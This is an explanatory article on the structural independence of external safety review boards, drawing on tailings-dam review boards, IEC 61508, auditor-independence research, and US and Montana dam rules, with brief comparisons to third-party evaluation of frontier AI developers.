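# Independence of External Safety Review Boards from the Organisations They Review

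## What is an external safety review board, and what makes it independent?

An external safety review board is a standing group of experts who examine an organisation's safety-critical technical decisions but are not its employees. Mining companies have used such boards for about half a century. Typically, a few senior engineers travel to a mine where a dam holds back the waste. The mine's staff and the dam's designers walk them over the dam, show them slides and instrument readings, and answer their questions. The engineers then confer privately and write a short report with recommendations, which goes to an executive of the company that hired them.

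That company is the operator, the organisation whose safety decisions are under review. An operator could also be a dam owner or a developer of AI models. In this example, the operator chose the engineers, pays them, supplied nearly everything they saw and will decide what to do with their advice. The value of their opinion to others, such as people living below the dam, depends partly on what stops the operator from using those powers to get the opinion it wants. The reviewers' character may be enough. Structural independence is protection that comes from rules on appointment, pay, information, authority and removal, rather than from character.

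### Dams that grow with the mine

Tailings are the ground-up rock and water left after a mill extracts the metal from ore. A mine usually pumps them as a slurry into a basin behind an embankment called a tailings dam. Builders raise a tailings dam in stages as the mine produces more waste, whereas they normally finish a water dam before the reservoir fills. In upstream raising, crews set each new bank partly on the waste behind the last one. This takes little fill, but the dam then rests partly on material that may be loose and wet. Downstream raising adds fill to the outer face, so the whole dam stands on prepared ground, but it needs far more material. Centreline raising goes straight up and is intermediate between the two.

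In a large survey of company disclosures, reported in *Towards Zero Harm*, a collection of papers on tailings safety (Oberle, Brereton and Mihaylova, 2020), upstream dams made up 37% of the facilities. Over 10% of all facilities had had a stability issue at some point, and the share was higher for upstream dams. Dams are also raised in stages, sometimes over decades, and each raise reopens the design. A single inspection at the start would therefore miss most of the important decisions, which is a reason for having a standing board.

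In mining, the external safety review board is called an Independent Tailings Review Board (ITRB), a panel of senior outside engineers that reviews a dam throughout its life. The first major one began work in the early 1970s at Syncrude's oil sands operation in Alberta, and a voluntary global standard from 2020 now requires one for the dams whose failure would do the most harm. *Leveraging Knowledge and Experience of a Well-Formed Independent Tailings Review Board* (Gerritsen, Johndrow and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's job from the perspective of those under review, since it was written by people who work for mining companies and the engineering firms that serve them. The board mainly assesses the work of the Engineer of Record, the engineer or firm responsible for confirming that the dam's design and performance are as intended. It typically reports to the Accountable Executive,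 who answers to the chief executive for tailings safety.

The board's role is quite limited. It carries out no investigations or analyses of its own. Its members receive the historical reports, but it is understood that they may not read them all. The board doesn't approve designs, and it typically has no authority to stop operations. It often meets twice a year during design and early construction, then less often, with four years as the longest acceptable gap. The operator sets the dates in consultation with the Engineer of Record. Gerritsen and colleagues think it appropriate for an operator to let board members take an unresolved safety concern to the chief executive, but in their account the operator still decides whether to grant that access.

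### Other bodies that check an operator

Review boards are easy to confuse with several other bodies. The main differences are in what each may see and decide.

| Body | What it may see | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| External safety review board | What the operator shows it, and what its members notice on site | Nothing binding; it gives advice |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it inspect or demand | Whether to license, penalise or shut down the operation |
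| Financial auditor | The accounts and the records behind them | Whether to give a clean opinion, a qualified one or none |
| Certifier | Evidence that a product or process meets a published standard | Whether to issue or withdraw a certificate |
| Internal safety team | Usually the most, and every day | Whatever management has delegated to it |
| Post-accident inquiry | Wreckage, records and witnesses, often with legal power to compel them | What caused the accident and what to recommend |

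A board can question a dam raise before anybody builds it, which an inquiry by definition can't do. But it has no power of its own to stop a mine from going ahead over its objections, whereas an auditor or a certifier can withhold a document that the company needs. Gerritsen and colleagues don't want boards to have such power, and warn operators against any arrangement that would even imply a power of approval. One reason is presumably that an Engineer of Record who could point to the board's approval would feel less responsible for the design.

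### What an AI developer holds

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Anyone can query a released product, and outside testers do learn from this. But a developer may run its most dangerous models only internally, or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves testers no public product to test. The developer also holds the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) and versions of the model without safety guardrails, which testers need to find out how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed.

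Access to records also matters, including records of how training went, what incidents occurred, what the company found in its own risk assessments, and who decided to release a model and why. A full account of how the company used its compute, the processing capacity needed to train, run or test models, could expose a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Without such an account, a reviewer has to take the developer's list of models on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar limit in the lowest of their four levels of AI audit, which typically takes a few weeks. Auditors at that level accept the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment.

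### Six channels of dependence

The mine and the AI laboratory look very different, but a reviewer can come to depend on either one through the same channels.

- Appointment and removal. Gerritsen and colleagues recommend that whoever pre-selects the board's members should hold technical responsibility for the dam within the company. So the person choosing the reviewers has a stake in what they find. The same person would probably also run the periodic assessment of the board, and the suggested criteria include the effect of its recommendations on production.
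- Pay. The mining company signs the contracts and sets the budget, and with the budget it settles how many days of attention the dam will get.
- Information. An ITRB learns about a dam mainly from site tours, discussions and presentations by the people whose work it is judging. If a weak layer in the foundation never makes it onto a slide, the board may well never discuss it.
- Tools and facilities. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model may have to do so on the developer's machines, where the developer could watch the tests and learn what to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent this.
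- Staff and careers. A board member's own firm may compete with the Engineer of Record for design work, and so stand to gain from a harsh review. Dependence can also run the other way, if a reviewer hopes for a job with the operator and goes easy on it.
- Control over publication. The ITRB's report goes to the Accountable Executive or a delegate, who passes it on to whoever else should have it. AI developers, as Brundage and colleagues describe current practice, can substantially influence whether an assessment based on confidential material appears at all.

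Removing one form of dependence on the reviewed organisation leaves the others in place. A charity could pay for the review of an AI model, for example, but the reviewers would still see only what the developer chose to show them. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer, see much more but depend more on its facilities and people.

### Independence of mind, in appearance and in structure

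The accounting profession's ethics codes distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. A reviewer has independence of mind if she reaches her conclusions without letting outside pressure influence them. She has independence in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would consider her independent after looking at her ties to the client. Suppose a mine chooses a retired professor for its dam review panel, pays her, and may drop her next year. She may well have independence of mind, since she has a good pension and a stubborn temper. But an outsider who knows only the contract can't tell, and would reasonably doubt her independence. Structural independence concerns the contract itself, specifically who could remove her and for what reasons. An outsider can check those terms, though they can't ensure that a timid reviewer will resist pressure.

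Software engineers have divided structural independence further. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that AI agents write, cites the standard IEEE 1012, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, checkers have technical independence if they form their own view of the problem, managerial independence if they choose what to check, and financial independence if the developer doesn't control their budget. The paper also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs still failed in correlated ways. Separation may therefore not be enough, since reviewers with no ties to an operator could still share its blind spots, particularly in a small field where everyone learned from the same few projects.

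### Independence by degrees: IEC 61508

Engineers who design automatic safety systems have a written scale for how much separation is enough. It appears in IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for equipment such as a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and higher levels require a more reliable safety function. *Functional Safety*, a university text (Lundteigen, 2026), compares the levels to the snow load a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house is. Independent assessors examine whether the work meets the standard by spot-checking the main documents and interviewing staff. This is a much lighter exercise than the word "assessment" may suggest. One or two people might prepare for a few days and spend a day or two on the visit.

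The required independence rises with the level. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the relevant table from the 2010 edition. Level 1 calls for an independent person. At level 2 a person is still acceptable, though a department is preferable. At level 3 the minimum is a department, with an outside organisation preferable, and at level 4 only an independent organisation will do. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) gives the reasoning: as the risk grows, the process needs stronger protection against people confirming their own beliefs, on top of protection against technical error. (Intertek sells these assessments, so it has an interest in the stricter reading.)

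IEC (2003), a sister standard for process plants, defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities under assessment and without direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work, and an independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations "by management and other resources". According to an extract from IEC 61508 in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a company may use an internal unit instead of an outside firm as the independent organisation if the unit's management and resources are separate from those of the main development.

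So the scale measures distance from the work. None of the three definitions covers who picks the assessor or who pays, which are the first two channels on the list above. Brundage and colleagues include payment in their scale for AI audits. At the third of its four levels, the money must come from a source other than the company under audit, but they say audits at that level are not yet feasible.

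The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one, but the third edition will probably replace it soon. Voting on the third edition, listed as IEC (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), moves independence into a binding annex, with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment.

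### Why reviewers can't simply keep their distance

Separating a reviewer further from the operator can make review harder, because the operator often has the expertise and evidence the reviewer needs. In AI, Brundage and colleagues note that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while third parties without a conflict of interest often lack the access to assess the risk.

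For dams, the shortage is mainly of people. Gerritsen and colleagues report that experienced board members are few, that many are winding down their careers, and that some sit on ten to twenty boards at once. They also want at least one member of each board to have design experience, especially in construction and operations. Engineers usually get that experience by working for mining companies or their consultants, so a rule that barred everyone who had done so would leave very few qualified candidates.

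Independent evidence is, in principle, easier to get at a mine than at an AI developer. A panel that distrusted the mine operator's soil data could ask for money and permission to drill its own boreholes, though ITRBs don't normally do this. An evaluator who distrusts a developer's account of an unreleased model has no comparable option, because the developer controls the systems that hold the model and its training records.

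## Why would a dependent reviewer hold back a finding?

A review only protects people outside the operator if the reviewer finds the problem and then reports it. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a financial audit by these two steps. It is the probability that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it:

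Quality = P(discover) × P(report, if discovered)

An audit reveals a breach only if the auditor both discovers and reports it, so a failure at either step undermines the audit. An auditor who discovers 90% of breaches and reports half of those reveals 45% of them, as does one who discovers half and reports 90%. DeAngelo meant the probability of both steps as the market judges it, since investors don't see the auditor at work. Similarly, if a dam review board's report mentions no serious concerns, an outsider can't tell whether the board found none or found one and left it out.

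### The price of an adverse report

In another paper from 1981, DeAngelo argued that expected income from a client weakens the second factor. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain why in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the client's business and books work. Firms competing for the job bid less than that year will cost them and count on making the money back later, when the work is cheaper. But the client can leave before they recover the loss, so it can use the threat of leaving as leverage over its current auditor.

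Suppose, as a made-up example, that a review contract is worth $1 million in future fees that the reviewer couldn't earn elsewhere. The reviewer has found a serious problem, and reporting it would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. If the reviewer says nothing, there is a 2% chance of being found out later, which would cost the reviewer $5 million in damages and lost work.

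- Expected cost of reporting: 40% × $1 million = $400,000
- Expected cost of silence: 2% × $5 million = $100,000

A reviewer is, on average, $300,000 better off holding back the finding. Penalties alone would make reporting it the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure rose above 8% or the penalty rose above $20 million.

Changing the contract is easier. A third party, such as a regulator, could appoint the reviewer for a fixed term that the operator can't cut short. An adverse report would then cost the reviewer no fees, while silence would still cost $100,000, so the reviewer would be better off financially by reporting. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed something similar for auditors, though they would let the audit committee of the client's board choose the firm. The client would hire an audit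 firm for a fixed term of perhaps five years, couldn't fire it before the term ended, and would then have to switch to another firm. The compulsory switch matters because, if the operator could renew the contract, the reviewer would face the original calculation again as the term ran out.

DeAngelo thought that large audit firms were better protected from this pressure even without such rules. Suppose the reviewer in the example has thirty other contracts of the same size and would lose all of them if its silence became known. The expected cost of silence is then 2% of $35 million, or $700,000, so reporting is cheaper. On this argument, an engineer who sits on ten or twenty dam review boards should be harder to pressure than one who sits on a single board.

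The people who write a report may not share their firm's incentives. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) looked at the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms. No client made up more than 0.2% of any firm's American business (measured by the sales of the companies it audited), but the average client made up about 8% of the business of the local office that signed its audit. A single client can matter far more than that to the partner in charge.

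A reviewer's remaining clients may also prefer one that stays silent. American auditors must issue an adverse opinion when they find a serious weakness in a large company's safeguards against accounting errors. In *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2022) studied clients that had not received an adverse opinion and found that audit offices that issued more of these opinions grew more slowly. An earlier version of the study, reported in Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*, covered 885 offices over 13 years. It found that after an office reported a weakness, its fees grew about 8% less the next year than they otherwise would have, in addition to what it lost when the criticised clients left.

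Individual partners seem to be penalised as well. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, tracked which clients audit firms assigned to partners who had issued such an opinion. According to an earlier version of the paper, excerpted in Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*, the consequences were worst when the client was important and the opinion was more of a judgement call. This is discouraging for safety review, where most important findings are judgement calls.

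### A reviewer who takes no fee

A reviewer can have the same incentive to hold back a finding when the developer controls its access rather than its fee. Suppose a non-profit group tests unreleased AI models, takes nothing from the developer and lives on donations. It can't test the models unless the developer keeps giving it access to them. If donors would give $1 million over the next few years for work that requires this access, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, the report has an expected cost of $400,000, as before.

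A conscientious reviewer may be even more likely to soften a finding to keep access than to keep a fee. She probably knows that softening it for a fee is wrong, but she can tell herself that keeping access will let her catch worse problems next year, and she may be right. She can use the same reasoning again next year. A fixed term would help reviewers who depend on access only if it guaranteed them entry and the same systems and records, whatever their last report said.

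### Bias without a decision

In the cases so far, the reviewer knows about the problem, weighs the consequences and chooses to keep quiet. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception. They argue that most compromised professionals don't notice they are being compromised, and call the process moral seduction. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, while sincerely believing they are being fair. They are also more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. A dam review board does no analysis of its own, so it is always responding to someone else's proposal.

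A reviewer can begin to hold back findings gradually. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond what is allowed, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was a mistake. By the fourth year, the auditor is helping the client hide what happened in earlier years. They offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to sign off Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, though it is hard to test on a single case. Reviewers of a dam that is raised in stages can face much the same situation. A board that accepted a thin safety margin at the last raise will find it awkward to reject the same margin at the next.

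If bias works this way, some popular remedies look weak. Good character doesn't help much, because the reviewer doesn't notice any bias to resist. Disclosing the conflict may even make the bias worse. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers were more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knew about their conflict of interest. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, describe the effect as a moral licence, meaning that advisers feel freer to act on an interest once they have disclosed it. Even a reader who takes the disclosure seriously doesn't know how far to discount the advice.

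In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can set a client's interest aside when they have good reason to. They put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company. The advisers commented on their own side's valuation. The experimenters then asked each adviser for a valuation that neither the buyer nor the seller would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. An adviser earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

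The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Bias could only lose them the bonus, so they presumably believed their numbers. They also greatly underestimated their bias. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. The experimenters gave some advisers a flat fee and others a share of their side's gains, while some could hope for future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. Working for one side was enough to produce the bias, which suggests that a flat fee, or no fee at all, wouldn't remove it.

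The volunteers were mostly in their twenties, the bonus was tiny, and nobody could sue them. They may also have repeated in private what they had already said in public, to be consistent. A separate experiment in the same paper used 139 auditors from the Big Four firms (nine later withdrew their answers). Each judged five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group accepted the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. Both groups judged the same accounts, so the client made a difference. The cases had no clear right answer, so we can't tell from the gap which group was closer to the truth.

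Those auditors had particular reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". The experimenters also asked some of them to work out their own figures before seeing the company's. This had no significant effect on how often they approved the accounts, though it might have been expected to make them less inclined to accept the company's figures.

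### Reputation, liability and conscience

The usual reply, which has some merit, is that reviewers have a good deal to lose by staying silent and that most take their duties seriously. Even the auditors who imagined working for the company turned down 71% of its accounts. Reynolds and Francis point out that if investors sued over a 10% fall in the value of a company the size of General Motors, the claim would exceed any Big Five firm's yearly worldwide revenue.

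They also checked whether local offices went easy on their biggest clients. Their sample was 2,439 American companies that had lost money or were running short of cash in 1996, of which 224 received a formal warning from their auditor that they might not survive the year. Such warnings make clients more likely to change auditors, so an office that feared for its fees should have spared its large clients. Instead, clients that were large relative to the office were slightly more likely to get a warning, though the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Auditors also appeared to allow these clients less room to adjust their reported profits. (Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, sent the paper to the American securities regulator to argue against part of its case for banning auditors from consulting for their clients.)

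The study is decent evidence against the simplest version of the fee argument, that more money from a client means more leniency. It can't show that auditors were strict enough overall, because Reynolds and Francis assume that auditors report objectively on small clients and look for a difference with large ones. That comparison would miss leniency towards all clients.

A more recent defence of auditing is that its faults do little harm. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) estimate that disclosures of serious accounting errors wipe out only about 0.025% of the stock market's average value in a year, and they consider audit opinions extraordinarily accurate. Yet American inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. Both findings can be true because most companies' accounts are probably sound, and a careless audit of sound accounts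 still gives the right answer. The second factor in DeAngelo's formula, the chance that an auditor reports a problem it has found, therefore matters only when the accounts contain a problem.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues concede that the evidence on whether hiring and firing harms audit quality is only indirect. When a critic, Nelson, urged reformers to collect more data first, they replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They think the threat of punishment is too distant and uncertain to outweigh the influence of a client who is in the room. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) give some idea of the uncertainty. The American regulator charged the auditor who had signed the accounts in 93 (17%) of the 533 cases of misrepresentation they studied. Many of the other auditors may have done nothing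 wrong, as the paper says, so the figure doesn't show how many escaped punishment they deserved.

Reputation should deter silence best where failures are common, follow soon after the review, and are easy to trace to it. Auditing meets these conditions fairly well, since auditors publish a signed opinion every year and false accounts are often exposed within a few years. Dam review meets them less well. Most dams never fail, so most reviewers who stay silent would never face any consequences. A failure may also come long after the review. If the $5 million penalty in the example arrived twenty years later, at 5% interest it would be worth about $1.9 million today, and the expected cost of silence would fall from $100,000 to about $38,000. A reviewer near retirement might not live to pay it. When a dam fails, outsiders may also struggle to connect the failure to a confidential report whose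 advice the operator was free to ignore.

Personal ethics doesn't weaken over time in this way, and it may be why many reviewers speak up when they would gain financially by staying silent. But a reviewer must recognise a problem before her ethics can lead her to report it, and unconscious bias makes her less likely to recognise it. This bias lowers DeAngelo's first factor, the chance of discovering a problem, as well as her second, the chance of reporting it, because a reviewer who has convinced herself that there is no problem hasn't discovered one.

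### Knowing enough to find the problem

Greater independence can also make a reviewer less likely to find a problem in the first place. In DeAngelo's argument, the auditor depends on the client because of what it has spent on learning about the client. That learning also helps it notice when something is wrong. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and that DeAngelo's link between an auditor's size and its ability to discover breaches is vague. But for a dam with forty years of drawings, borehole logs and design changes, familiarity seems very likely to help.

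Suppose a reviewer who works closely with the operator finds 70% of serious problems but reports only half of those, so outsiders learn of 35%. A reviewer with no ties to the operator reports everything she finds, but she finds only 30%. If the first reviewer had a secure position and reported 90% of what she found, outsiders would learn of 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it may be better to protect a well-informed reviewer than to look for one with no connection to the operator.

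Opponents of compulsory rotation, the last step in the five-year proposal, say that a new auditor will miss things. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues answer that a long, cosy relationship is just as dangerous. They cite studies in which audit quality declined as the relationship lengthened, though they admit that research on compulsory rotation itself is mixed. A dam review board that replaced all its members every five years would lose everyone who remembered why the builders had changed the design at an earlier raise. Staggered terms would preserve some of that memory, but also some of the old loyalties.

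## How are mining and dam review panels appointed, informed and empowered?

The mining industry's main code for tailings dams, the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), calls for a standing Independent Tailings Review Board (ITRB) and, separately, a periodic safety review by a contractor who can't do two in a row. The aim is to combine reviewers who know a dam's history with one who sees it fresh. The operator hires both the board and the contractor. The standard came from the Global Tailings Review, which the industry's association, the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), convened with the UN Environment Programme and an investor network, the Principles for Responsible Investment, after a dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019. The standard is voluntary, and some governments and lenders also have their own panel rules, several of which give an outsider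 a say in who sits on the panel.

### The global standard, clause by clause

The standard has five classes of dam, from Low to Extreme, and the operator classifies each dam by the worst effect its failure could be expected to have on people, the environment or the economy. A failure in the Very High class would probably kill between 10 and 100 people, and one in the Extreme class more than 100. Under Requirement 8.7, the operator must appoint an ITRB for dams in these two classes. For a dam in the High class, whose failure might kill up to ten people, a single senior independent reviewer is enough.

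The operator classifies each dam using its own study of where the waste would flow if it failed. Under Requirement 4.2, the board or the single reviewer checks this process, but if the operator has rated a dam too low, there may be only the single reviewer to notice the error.

Under an annex, the Accountable Executive appoints the board, which reports to that same executive. Under 8.7, members must certify in writing that they follow "best practices for engineers in avoiding conflicts of interest", but the standard doesn't list those practices. The glossary defines an independent reviewer as a third party who has never been directly involved in the design or operation of that particular dam. A consultant who designs the same company's other dams would meet this definition, as would a former employee who worked at another of its mines.

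Under Requirement 10.6, the board's work continues "at appropriate intervals" from planning and siting through construction and operation to closure. Other clauses direct particular documents to the board, such as the comparison of possible sites for a new dam, the report on design assumptions, and the risk assessments. If the Engineer of Record decides that an old dam can't feasibly meet the standard's design criteria, the board reviews and comments on that decision, and the Accountable Executive approves other measures to reduce the risk.

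The board has one power that resembles a veto. A closed dam counts as in "safe closure" only when the ITRB or senior reviewer has confirmed that it poses no ongoing material risk and the Accountable Executive has signed off. A board that refused to confirm this could keep the operator under duties that would otherwise end. It has no comparable power to stop the operator from raising the height of a dam.

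Under requirement 10.5, a separate dam safety review takes place at least every five years for dams in the top two classes and every ten years for the rest. It covers management as well as engineering. The same contractor can't review a dam twice in a row, so it has less to lose from a harsh report, for the same reasons that make fixed terms attractive in auditing. This protection is only partial, because two firms could take turns, and either could hope for work at the operator's other mines. The standard doesn't limit how long ITRB members may serve.

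Requirement 15.1 lists what the operator must publish. For an existing dam, the annual disclosure includes:

- a description of the dam and its consequence class;
- a summary of the risk assessment;
- a summary of the material findings of the annual performance reviews and the dam safety review;
- the dates of the last and next dam safety reviews.

The operator defines what counts as "material", subject to local regulations, though an auditor may later examine its definition. The list does not include the ITRB's reports, even in summary. Under requirement 15.2, people with a stake in the dam can ask for more information relevant to its safety, and an operator that refuses must explain why. An operator could therefore refuse to give a village below the dam the board's latest report, as long as it explained its refusal.

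The standard also gives nobody outside the company a role in choosing the board's members, and it doesn't protect them from dismissal. It requires regular communication between the Accountable Executive and the company's directors, but doesn't provide for the ITRB to communicate with the directors itself. Requirement 12.2 might help a member who speaks up, because it forbids the operator to discharge or otherwise retaliate against a whistleblower who raises a concern about the dam in good faith. A board member might well count as a whistleblower, but it would be hard to prove that a company had declined to renew the member's contract in retaliation.

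### A board at work

The operator uses the board's terms of reference to settle much of what the standard leaves open. Gerritsen and colleagues want this document to cover the board's purpose, the level of detail it will receive, and how the operator will handle its advice. They think every board needs a geotechnical engineer with experience of tailings dams, and usually a specialist in groundwater and another in floods and dam breaks. A complex dam may need a second geotechnical engineer. They also value having an academic and someone from outside the local regulatory system. Members should understand the mine's business case, which helps them give practical advice but also makes them aware of what that advice will cost.

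In practice, boards can be smaller. After an ore-processing facility failed catastrophically at the Eagle gold mine in the Yukon, Fuerte Metals changed its plans for a similar one at its proposed Coffee project. Canadian Mining Journal's *Sweeping changes announced for Fuerte Metals’ proposed Coffee Gold Project* reported that the company named a review board with two initial members when it announced a new Engineer of Record.

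Preparation for a meeting can start a year or more ahead because members are hard to book. A few months beforehand, the Engineer of Record and the mine's tailings engineer draft the agenda. Gerritsen and colleagues recommend sending the presentations about two weeks before the meeting and warn presenters never to show a stability analysis without the evidence for the soil strengths it assumes. The people under review therefore decide most of what the board will discuss, but the board can examine a topic in detail at its own discretion. The operator should also ask it both open-ended and specific questions, and longer visits should include a closed session for the board to talk privately.

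Some operators supply a template for the board's report. Gerritsen and colleagues want the board to speak with "one voice" and to mark which recommendations are essential and which are just nice to have. A single ranked list is easier to act on, but if two members think a slope is safe and the third doesn't, an executive who reads the agreed text may never learn of the disagreement.

The operator then enters each recommendation in an action tracker, which records whether it is still open and, if so, why. When the operator rejects a recommendation, it should write down its reasons and discuss them with the board. Board members may leave if the operator repeatedly rejects their advice.

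Gerritsen and colleagues don't suggest a fixed term. Boards can go long periods without turnover, and members often outlast the mine's own staff. The reasons they give for changing a board include retirement, the need for new expertise as a mine approaches closure, and the board "no longer functioning effectively". In practice, the operator judges whether a board is functioning effectively, and could decide that it isn't because its members have stopped reading the documents or because they keep asking for expensive changes.

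### Rules that give a regulator a say

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses US hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own. Its predecessor first required inspections by outside consultants in 1965. The rules changed little between 1981 and December 2021, when FERC rewrote them after spillway damage at Oroville Dam in California forced the evacuation of nearly 188,000 people. FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) explains the changes. The consultants come every five years rather than serving as a standing board, and they alternate between a fairly narrow inspection and a much deeper assessment.

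The dam's owner still proposes and hires the consultants. But under the current regulation, eCFR's *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022), they can't begin until the director of FERC's dam safety division approves the team in writing. The director can also turn down a consultant for good cause, such as FERC having rejected one of that person's reports within the past five years. A consultant who pleases owners with weak reports therefore risks losing work, which partly offsets the commercial pressure to be lenient.

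A consultant can't be an employee of the owner, have been one in the previous two years, or have acted as its agent. Consultants may have done technical work on the dam before, but the team must divide its tasks so that nobody evaluates their own work. These rules are stricter on former employees than the global standard, but more lenient on people who have worked on the same dam.

The rules on information differ even more. The owner must give the consultants everything they need, and the consultants must reach "a full understanding" of the dam's design, construction and condition. In the deeper assessment, they examine the assumptions and calculations behind the existing safety analyses and do new calculations where necessary. If they disagree with an analysis or can't review it, for example because the owner has lost the records, they must recommend a new one.

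The report must identify any dissenting views among the consultants, and everyone responsible for the report must declare that its conclusions are independent of the owner. The owner files the report with FERC. The owner may propose an alternative to a recommendation, including doing nothing, but must justify this to FERC, which can change the plan. This is a form of comply or explain, in which the owner must either follow a recommendation or give reasons for refusing it, and the regulator can reject those reasons. The owner must also ensure that the report meets all the rules, so it has a legitimate reason to query a draft.

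Under Montana Code Annotated's *Independent review panel* (2025), a mining company that wants to build or expand a tailings dam names at least three panel members, and the state's environment department may reject any of them. The company keeps proposing names until the department has approved three, and it signs the contracts and pays the costs. Members can't work for the company, the designer, the Engineer of Record or the builder, and most of them must be licensed engineers. They are entitled to the design document and any other information they request. Their signed report goes to both the company and the department.

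Montana's current statute and the original version, Montana Code Annotated's *Independent review panel* (2015), both call the panel's determination "conclusive". Under the original version, however, the Engineer of Record could revise the design and certify it without showing it to the panel again. Since 2025, the Engineer of Record can certify the revised design only after the panel agrees in writing that it addresses the panel's recommendations. The recommendations therefore bind the company on the design, although the state still decides whether to issue the permit.

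Under Montana Legislature's *HB 699* (2025), the panel also has powers after the design stage. It decides how often to meet, but must meet at least once a year while a new dam is being built and at least every five years afterwards. It inspects the dam, interviews staff, and must tell the department immediately about any imminent threat to people or the environment. The company has 60 days to answer the panel's report with a plan for corrective action, and the panel decides whether the plan would work. A company that fails to carry out the plan on schedule faces enforcement by the state.

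The 2025 changes also protect members from personal liability for anything they do or fail to do on the panel. This means a company can't threaten to sue a member over a harsh finding, but people harmed by a failure also can't sue a member who kept quiet, which removes one penalty that might deter silence.

A panel with this much power doesn't necessarily do its own engineering. *Montana Resources 6560 Amendment Report IRP Review* (Robertson, Smith and van Zyl, 2025) assesses a plan to raise the Yankee Doodle tailings dam in Butte by 110 feet, enough to store waste until about 2056. The panel that wrote it dates from 2015 and has had site tours and updates every year. It received the final design reports between September 2024 and March 2025 and signed its review in May 2025. Reproducing the design calculations was outside its scope, so it judged whether the concepts and assumptions were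 reasonable.

The panel largely agreed with the designer, Knight Piésold, which is also the Engineer of Record's firm. Robertson and colleagues list several uncertainties about the dam's stability, including how much strength the soil beneath it might lose in an earthquake. But they took the list from the designer's report, so a reader can't tell what the panel would have found without it. The panel also endorsed a 2022 risk assessment in which one of its members had taken part. Taking part may have been a good way for him to learn about the dam, but FERC's rules would probably have required someone else to evaluate his contribution.

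British Columbia rewrote its mining code in 2016, after a tailings dam failed at Mount Polley. The code requires a mine with a tailings dam to have an independent tailings review board (ITRB) unless the regulator exempts it. The mine chooses the members and sends the regulator their qualifications and the board's terms of reference. Each year the mine files a summary of the board's activities, which covers whether the work under review met the board's expectations of reasonably good practice and whether anything had compromised the dam. The members sign the summary to confirm its accuracy, so the company can't soften it without their knowledge, but the regulator gets less detail than it would from the full reports.

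The World Bank has similar rules for large dams it finances. The borrower, often a government or a state-owned utility, appoints and pays a panel of at least three experts whom the Bank finds acceptable. The panel advises the borrower, and the Bank receives copies of its reports. The panel's advice isn't binding in itself, but a borrower that ignores it may have to explain why to the Bank, which is lending it money.

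| Rules | Who appoints | Who can reject or remove members | Who pays | What the panel must see | Who receives the report | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global standard | The Accountable Executive | Only the operator | The operator, in practice | Risk assessments, the design basis and some other documents | The Accountable Executive | Advice, except that "safe closure" needs a reviewer's confirmation |
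| US hydropower | The owner proposes a team | FERC must approve the team and can refuse a consultant | The owner | All information needed for the review | The owner, who files it with FERC | The owner must follow it or justify an alternative to FERC |
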